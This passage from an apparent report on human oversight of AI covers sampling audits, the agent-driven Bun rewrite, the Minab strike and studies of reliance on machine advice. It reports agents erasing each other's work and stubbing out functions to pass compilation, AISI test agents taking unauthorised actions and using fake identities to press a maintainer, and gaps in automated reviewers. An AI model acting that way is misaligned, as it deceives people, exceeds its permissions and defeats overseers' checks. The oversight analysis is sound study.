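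Two randomised trials from 2026 tested similar scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial shows that the score helped supervisors, but it did not test whether they were right when they departed from it.

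*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in which teams of about five social workers decided which of 4,681 reports to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for a randomly chosen group of families. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply choose the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, because the score summarised a family's history, they were freer to discuss what had changed since.

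The county could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done. They concluded that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That comparison is weaker evidence than the finding that injuries fell, which comes directly from the random assignment.

These teams may have done better than the bail judges because they discussed each new allegation together and could add what they knew from earlier investigations. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

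## The case for checking samples, plans and rules when machines outpace people

The social workers in the last of those trials had time to discuss each family because reports of abuse arrive only as fast as people phone them in. AI agents work much faster. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a software project in which agents saved up to 695 changes in one hour. If a company's agents took 10,000 actions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to read each one, reading one day's actions would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks.

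Some engineers and researchers conclude that people should stop approving single actions and instead decide in advance what agents may do, approve the plan for each piece of work, and check samples of the results. An automated reviewer, a second AI system that reads each action before it takes effect, would handle routine approvals. This argument applies even to people who are good judges and monitors, because someone who never missed an error could still read only 960 actions in an eight-hour day.

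One plan may cover thousands of actions, so approving a plan saves a lot of reading. Users of Claude Code already reject far more plans than single commands. But an agent can depart from its plan, so someone still has to check what it did.

### What a sample can find

Let *p* be the share of actions that contain an error, and suppose a reviewer picks *n* actions at random. Each is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore:

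1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for three error rates, with the reading time at 30 seconds per action.

| Actions read | Reading time | Error in 1 of 20 | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 99.4% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | about 4 hours | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 25 hours | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A reviewer who reads for 50 minutes will almost certainly find a fault that affects one action in 20, but will usually miss one that affects one in 1,000.

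These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, they must check about 22,000 actions for a 95% chance of noticing one. That is more than the agents produce in two days. Someone who read all 10,000 of one day's actions, ten of them wrong, would have a 77% chance of noticing at least one error. Inattention therefore sharply reduces the benefit of a larger sample, though an auditor working without interruptions might do better than those testers.

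Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a fault is. If a reviewer reads 400 actions and finds the same fault in 20, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so an estimate from 400 actions is about as precise for a million actions as for 10,000, and people don't have to check more as the machine does more. The reviewer will miss some faults, which makes the estimate too low, but the company can correct for this by planting known errors. If the reviewer finds half of the planted errors, the real number of faults is probably about twice what the reviewer reported, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

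Sampling is unlikely to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose one of the 10,000 actions deletes a customer database that has no backup. A random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it, and auditors usually read samples after the actions have taken effect. Errors can also remain when a sample contains none. If 3,000 sampled actions are all sound, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000, which still allows up to ten errors a day.

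It makes more sense to review every dangerous action and only a sample of the others. If only 50 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, a person can read all 50 in 25 minutes before they take effect. But at this speed, only a written rule or another machine can pick them out.

Sampling also does little for a person harmed by a mistake. An audit might show a bank that 2% of its refusals are wrong without identifying the wrong ones outside the sample. The loan applicant who had been on parental leave would still need a way to appeal. But if the auditors trace the errors to a common cause, such as how the software treats a temporary fall in income, the bank can find and reopen every refusal that involved one.

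### Half a million lines in 11 days

Sumner's project to translate Bun is one of the best-documented cases of a person supervising far more work than anyone could read. Bun, which Sumner created, is a tool that runs JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Sumner wanted to translate it into Rust, which catches many such mistakes before a program runs.

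Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the work. In May 2026 one engineer did it in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once. The copies added about a million lines of code, which would take one person about 1,400 hours to read once at five seconds a line.

Sumner replaced most of that reading with other checks, starting with a plan. Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide for all the agents. Agents also produced a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both documents, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

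Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious errors, including code that would have released the same piece of memory twice.

Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could then run on both the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on every type of computer and he had made sure the tests were really running.

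Sumner also watched the agents' output for signs that the process was going wrong. Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a folder began setting aside and erasing each other's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when the agents were trying to get the program to compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. In both cases Sumner corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the work.

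The translation introduced 19 known faults, and the team has fixed them all. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both performed a step and checked the result. Rust drops that kind of check from the release version, and the step disappeared with it, so the feature worked while developers were debugging but failed for users.

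Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and so has an interest in presenting the project as a success. But anyone can inspect the code, and many people use it. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks other teams could repeat the process if they had extremely robust tests and a motivated engineer who knew the program very well. Few tasks can be tested as thoroughly as this one. The old program supplied the right answer for almost any input, but nothing comparable exists for an agent deciding which old branches a colleague still needs. Sumner also read a lot of the new code side by side with the original, so the project doesn't show that people can supervise an agent without reading its work.

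### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours they struck more than 1,000 targets, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one every 86 seconds on average. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for the strikes.

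On the first day, one strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, so the public account depends heavily on unnamed officials.

The average of 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone had to check a target, because many people can work at once and much of the checking happens before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Minab compound probably came from a list built by the United States over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Human reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if something looked odd, ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

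Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. American databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had apparently separated it from the neighbouring base by 2017 and it had its own website. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The officials said the pace of the first day left less time for extra confirmation. Nobody from the teams responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the launch. The team at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one.

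Accounts of the software's role differ. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date records. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list, and argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency".

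The accounts describe different problems, and each could be true of different officers. Officers who took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound made an error of omission, and they needed to know what the software did not check. Those who saw a warning and went ahead were not deferring to the machine, and they needed more time or different orders.

Anyone who approved the strike using the old record had little chance of spotting the error, however carefully they read it. Checking a sample of the records against recent satellite images could have revealed a wider problem. If one record in 50 was out of date, a sample of 200 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one. The sample would probably not have included this school, but finding any outdated record would have given commanders a reason to recheck the whole list.

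Since the strike, Palantir has added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases and that officials say human commanders make the final decision.

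### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 a human reviewer did stop an AI agent from causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set several models a difficult cybersecurity exercise. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

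The maintainer was in a better position than a programmer approving prompts from a trusted assistant, because the proposal came from a stranger and could not become part of the project unless the maintainer accepted it. This probably made suspicion easier, though one success cannot show how often maintainers catch such changes. AISI considers the margin narrow, because the outcome depended on people being vigilant and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

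AISI's staff were not approving each action. They learned of the problem three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

### Who reviews the automated reviewer?

Anthropic built a reviewer of this kind for Claude Code. The agent can read files without review because reading changes nothing, and it can edit files within the project without review because the programmer can inspect the edits later. An AI model called a classifier judges the remaining actions. In a quick first pass it flags anything doubtful, and in a slower second pass it reasons about the flagged actions. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

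Such a reviewer can keep up with the agents and doesn't get bored. A company can also test it on thousands of old cases before relying on it, which would be expensive with people.

The classifier still missed 17% of a small set of dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared record. The user would have known at once that they hadn't meant that. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

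Critics also object that an automated reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent it reviews, especially if both use the same model. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 80% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both, but if the second misses everything the first missed, 20% do, the same as with one reviewer.

Sumner's project may contain an example. Nineteen faults got past the Claude that wrote the code, two Claudes that reviewed it, and the tests. Many involved code that looked right because it closely resembled the original, and several copies of one model might all overlook such faults. But human reviewers might have overlooked them too, and Sumner did not compare the reviewing agents with people or with another company's model.

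Hiding the agent's reasoning from the reviewer removes one source of shared error. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad command. This is like asking a judge to form a view of a defendant before seeing the risk score. Hiding the reasoning doesn't address mistakes that both models learned in training, which a different kind of check, such as an ordinary test, is more likely to catch.

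Mathematicians can use a program called Lean to check a proof step by step, so the result does not depend on another AI model's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) quotes the researcher Thang Luong, who warns of "proof indigestion" as AI systems produce results faster than people can review them. Luong wants automated verification to become standard. Few other fields have anything like Lean. A biologist testing an AI-generated idea about ageing, for example, has to wait for cells to grow.

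Someone must also check the automated reviewer, and if a third AI system did that job, it would need checking too. Supporters answer that people can measure how well the reviewer works without repeating its work. A company might plant 100 dangerous actions and count how many the reviewer blocks. If it blocks 80, it probably catches between 70% and 90% of actions of that kind. The company would also have to count false alarms and repeat the test whenever the agent or the reviewer changed. Sumner did a similar but less formal check by reading the reviewing agents' comments to see whether they were catching real discrepancies.

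### Cases that nobody foresaw

Planted errors and rules can only cover dangers that someone has thought of. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people on the internet, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Sumner forbade the agents to set aside each other's work only after they had started doing it. When programmers turn on Claude Code's automated reviewer, Anthropic cancels some of the broad permissions they granted earlier, such as permission to run any command, because these would let the most dangerous actions bypass the reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of such permissions is bound to be incomplete.

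One remedy is to list what agents may do and forbid everything else. Sumner adopted this approach for the commands that manage saved work, allowing agents only to save specific files. AISI used to give agents internet access in evaluations by default, but now requires a justification first. This kind of rule causes more false alarms, because it also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to permit. If it blocks too many, people will be tempted to grant broad permissions again.

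Agents can also follow an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose, as they did when they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. The program compiled more easily, as Sumner had asked, but it no longer did its job. Reading a sample of the results is a good way to find such failures, because agents that misunderstand an instruction often repeat the mistake many times.

### Slowing the machine down

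Supporters of direct human control reply that people choose how fast the machine works. A company with one reviewer could limit its agents to the 960 actions a day that the reviewer can read. It could also hire more reviewers, or restrict the agents to a part of the system where they can do little damage.

Going more slowly gives up some of the benefit, but not necessarily most of it. Reading Bun's new code once would take 1,400 hours, only about a quarter of what three engineers work in a year. But it's doubtful that anyone could stay attentive through a million lines of mostly sound code.

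Making actions reversible often has fewer drawbacks than slowing them down, and it makes sampling more useful. If a server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, an auditor who finds a wrong deletion a week later can still restore the branch, and so can the colleague who comes back from holiday. Sumner's team used a similar safeguard with the new version of Bun. It merged the code before making it the official release, which gave users a chance to report faults first.

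No one can reverse a missile strike, so the only options are to slow the process or limit it. Suppose a thorough check of one target takes half an hour. Checking a thousand targets would then take 500 hours, or 25 hours each for 20 people. Torpey reports that the civilian-harm teams across the Defense Department had fewer than 20 people. If half an hour is roughly right, the shortage of checking had more to do with staffing and priorities than with limits on how fast people can think.

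Military commanders have good reason to want speed when a target can move or fire back. The head of Central Command said during the war that AI tools helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. The argument for speed is weaker when the target is a building that had been on a list for years, although commanders also wanted an overwhelming first day.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would not save the first victims, but the pause would keep the same fault from causing more deaths while investigators looked for it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine makes the decision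 matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Without that check, Lewis said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

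## Do people follow machine advice too much or too little?

Kahneman wanted machines to make the final decision because he thought people reject too much good advice, whereas researchers who study automation bias worry that people accept too much bad advice. The two problems need different remedies. If a bank's loan officers keep reversing sound automated decisions, the bank should limit overrides. If they fail to correct wrong ones, it should give them more time and better information.

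Researchers call rejecting correct advice underreliance and accepting wrong advice overreliance, and one person can do both. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, criticise the common idea that people should follow a system about as often as it is right. Suppose an AI system is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer accepts 80 of its answers at random. On average, 16 of the accepted answers will be wrong and 16 of the 20 rejected ones will be right, so the officer will make only 68 correct decisions despite following the system as often as it is right.

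### Two results that seem to conflict

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In several experiments, the forecasts were of how well MBA students would do, and participants earned more if the ones they chose were accurate. Participants who first saw how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

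Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. When the task was to guess a person's weight, everyone received essentially the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. According to Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from a person. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people predicted romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

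Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's had no record of the algorithm's errors. Logg's participants could also move part of the way towards the advice instead of picking one forecaster. When they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, their preference for the algorithm weakened. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

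Preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's does not amount to overreliance. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is biased, the most accurate way to combine them is to give the advice this weight:

best weight on the advice = *H*² / (*H*² + *A*²)

*H* is the typical size of the person's errors (the standard deviation of those errors), and *A* is the same measure for the algorithm. If the two are equally accurate, the person should move 50% of the way towards the advice. If the algorithm's errors are typically half as large, the person should move 80% of the way. Someone who moves 45% of the way may therefore like algorithms and still give their advice too little weight.

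### Doctors with two equally accurate tests

To show that people give a machine's advice too little weight, researchers need to know how much weight it deserves. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) solved this problem by telling doctors exactly how accurate the machine was.

Researchers asked 372 Danish family doctors about six imaginary patients who might have a bacterial urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection from the symptoms, saw a test result, and estimated it again. Some saw the result of a dipstick, a paper strip that doctors routinely use to test urine. Others saw a prediction by an AI tool that used the patient's medical records. The researchers told both groups that their test gave a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones.

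The tests were equally accurate, so they should have changed the doctors' minds equally. But the dipstick moved the average estimate by 18.5 percentage points and the AI by about 11, or 41% less. About 34% of the doctors with the AI barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The doctors who barely responded to the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but they prescribed much as the others did.

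The doctors also misjudged what the AI's results meant. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise it to 67%, because infected patients test positive twice as often as uninfected ones (80% against 40%). A negative result should lower it to 25%, because uninfected patients test negative three times as often as infected ones (60% against 20%). A negative result is therefore more informative than a positive one. The doctors allowed for this when they used the dipstick, but they treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative. As a result, they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

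In three further cases, the doctors saw both results. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. These doctors still changed their estimates almost as much as doctors who were told the two results were independent, in effect counting the dipstick twice. So doctors from the same sample gave too little weight to the AI alone and too much to the AI and the dipstick together.

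The AI tool was imaginary, so the doctors had no experience of using it. They may have been reasonably cautious about an accuracy figure they couldn't check, although the researchers had asked them to assume the tool was clinically approved. Doctors who had used such a tool for a year might respond differently.

### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked about 1,500 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants received feedback after every decision. They could look things up online, and they earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They also saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true.

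Participants gave the AI's ratings too little weight. When the AI rated a statement below 33% or above 69% likely to be true, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer. They were more useful when the rating was closer to 50%, and were right 62% of the time on statements rated exactly 50%.

A second experiment with 2,000 people compared several ways of dividing the work.

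| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the AI's rating | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, and otherwise people who don't see its rating | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, and otherwise people who see its rating | 74.9% |

Both arrangements that combined people with the AI did better than the AI alone, so people added something. But almost all the benefit came from giving them the right statements to check. Showing them the AI's rating of those statements made no measurable difference.

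People also checked less when the AI was confident. In the first experiment, they spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely. They relied on the AI enough to check less, but not enough to follow it. Checking less did little harm to the quality of their own evidence, except on the few statements that the AI rated as probably false.

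Most of the lost accuracy came from participants' overconfidence in their own evidence. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points.

Professional radiologists seem to make the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. A simple formula shows the difference between the two groups:

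final odds = (odds from own evidence)ᶜ × (odds from the AI)ᵇ

If the two sources are independent and half of all statements are true, *b* and *c* should both be 1. The fact-checkers had a *b* of 0.8 and a *c* of 1.6, so they gave their own evidence far too much weight. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *c* of 0.87, so they weighed their own evidence fairly well but largely ignored the AI.

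Suppose you think a claim is 60% likely to be true (odds of 1.5) and the AI puts it at 20% (odds of 0.25). Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of 27%. Someone who weighed the evidence as the fact-checkers did would arrive at 39%, and someone who weighed it as the radiologists did would arrive at 50%. Both give the AI's view too little influence, but the fact-checker needs to be less sure of their own judgement, while the radiologist needs a reason to trust the AI.

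Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two studies, which also used different tasks and different methods of estimating the weights.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, they estimated how accurate decisions would be with a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. It classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. If people saw its ratings and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement would give people about 14% of the statements to decide and reach 86.7% accuracy. This projection assumes that people would respond to the new model's ratings just as they did to GPT-4o's. If they did, their habit of giving the AI too little weight would lower accuracy more as the AI improved.

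### Errors that people let through

People may still be bad at catching an AI's mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a mistake that was easy to find. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. That mark was too low for pupils with four correct answers, who deserved 8, and too high for pupils with one, who deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked them what mark they would give.

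If the teachers had all kept the harsh mark, their marks would have been 3 points from the fair one. Their final marks were 1.4 points away on average when they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark, and 1.6 points away when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22% of the average error when teachers thought the proposal came from a colleague.

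With the lenient mark, teachers ended up 1.9 points away when it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.8 when it was labelled as an AI's, not a significant difference. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, though a direct comparison found a significant difference between the two situations.

The label affected teachers' corrections less than the headline figure suggests. Teachers left almost half of the harsh error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had given the mark, although the correct answers were marked on the page. They may have been anchored on the 5, or they may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve an 8. The study can't separate these explanations, because every teacher saw a proposed mark. It shows that the AI label made teachers somewhat worse at correcting the error, but it doesn't show that they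 would have marked accurately without AI.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because harshness made it seem competent. Their evidence is weak, because they asked for the teachers' opinions of the marker only after the teachers had given their own marks, and because their article is inconsistent about the results. They report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both situations, but also that the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

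*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), since published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports the data-labelling experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Its results also show which mistakes people miss. The researchers gave each of 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

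Workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with figures from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were on the screen. Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without suggestions, so workers may have missed some of these errors because the task was difficult rather than because they trusted the AI.

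Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This extra effort made people less likely to correct errors, but it also led them to raise fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no worse, and by one measure slightly better, at 68% against 66%. In terms of signal detection theory, the extra effort made people demand more evidence before they rejected a figure, without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

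Workers who disliked AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This doesn't mean that employers should hire sceptics as overseers, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and enthusiasts could be more accurate where errors are rarer. On Beck's mix of tables, a sceptic who rejected 75% of wrong figures and 25% of right ones would be right 75% of the time, and an enthusiast who rejected 65% of wrong figures and 15% of right ones would be right 74% of the time. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the sceptic's accuracy would stay at 75%, but the enthusiast's would rise to 84%. The sceptic would still catch more of the errors, which may matter more than overall accuracy if a missed error would do serious harm.

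### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of this research. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the review expresses each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much performance varied.

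On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better performer of the two, person or AI, working alone by 0.23. The first comparison shows whether AI helps people. Testing whether a human check improves an AI system's decisions requires comparing the combination with the AI alone.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

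In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people given the same kind of AI help did worse than the AI alone on one task, but better than either people or the AI alone on another. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The hotel-review readers had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

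The review also found losses in tasks where people chose between fixed options, and a small average gain in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most oversight means accepting or rejecting something, so it belongs with the tasks that showed losses. In over 95% of the arrangements, the person received the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

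A later analysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful. The typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, people and AI together performed 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse without such feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's view that skill depends on feedback, but no experiment in the collection varied only the feedback, so the analysis does not establish that feedback caused the improvement. Agarwal's fact-checkers received feedback after every statement and still gave the AI too little weight.

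Human judgement can also add to an AI's without a person making the final decision. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. So the doctors knew things that could improve the AI's answers. In many of the experiments on advice, the difficulty is that one person has to decide, case by case, when to trust that knowledge over the machine's.

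### How both complaints can be true

A person can give an AI's advice too little weight on average and still miss most of its errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 900 of them correct, and rejecting a decision reverses it. The table shows three hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 765 of 900 (85%) | 60 of 100 | 805 |
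| Trusting | 873 of 900 (97%) | 90 of 100 | 883 |
| Discerning | 873 of 900 (97%) | 50 of 100 | 923 |

The wary reviewer overrides the AI 175 times, and 135 of those overrides are mistakes. Researchers who study overrides, as in the field studies of hiring and bail, would correctly conclude that this person should follow the AI more. But the reviewer also misses 60 of the AI's 100 errors, so researchers who plant errors and count the misses would correctly conclude that the same person follows it too much.

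A wary reviewer who is told to trust the AI more might end up like the trusting reviewer, who makes fewer mistakes overall but catches only 10 errors. Telling the trusting reviewer to be more suspicious could undo that gain. Neither instruction helps reviewers tell the AI's right decisions from its wrong ones, and only that ability makes the discerning reviewer better than the AI alone.

The experiments suggest why so few people are discerning. People give their own opinion too much weight when they have one, as the fact-checkers did. They check less when the AI seems sure, and they miss errors that take specialist knowledge to see. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also fit this pattern, since they often ignored the AI but still absorbed its bias against women.

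Some of the results still conflict. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it err, but Beck's workers treated later figures the same whether the first three had all been right or all been wrong. Perhaps this is because Beck's workers had to find the errors themselves, and those who missed them had no reason to lose confidence. Nobody has convincingly explained why teachers defer to an AI's harsh marks more than to its lenient ones. Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so it is also unclear whether people's habits would change over months of working with the same system.

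## Can reviewers catch rare errors in a long series of approvals?

In many of the experiments on machine advice, errors were common. Most of the figures that counted in Beck's study of emissions tables were wrong, and every Greek teacher saw a mark that needed correcting. But nearly all the commands people approve for an AI agent are harmless, and a programmer may approve hundreds before reaching one that would do damage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and signal detection theory helps to separate the possible reasons.

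### Ability and threshold

The theory assumes that each action looks dangerous to the reviewer to some degree. Dangerous actions look worse than harmless ones on average, but some harmless commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. The reviewer picks a threshold and stops anything that looks more dangerous than that. How often the reviewer is right depends on how different the two groups look and where the threshold is.

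The usual measure of the distance between the groups is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1 and 98% about 2. Both participants in the memory test from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science have a d′ of 2. The first, with rates of 84% and 16%, scores 1 − (−1), and the second, with rates of 98% and 50%, scores 2 − 0. A d′ of 0 means that someone can't tell the two kinds of item apart. The formula assumes that both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, which is only roughly true of most tasks.

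### Where the threshold should be

A reviewer who wants to keep costs down should stop an action when letting it through would cost more on average than stopping it. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, this means stopping an action when:

strength of evidence > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

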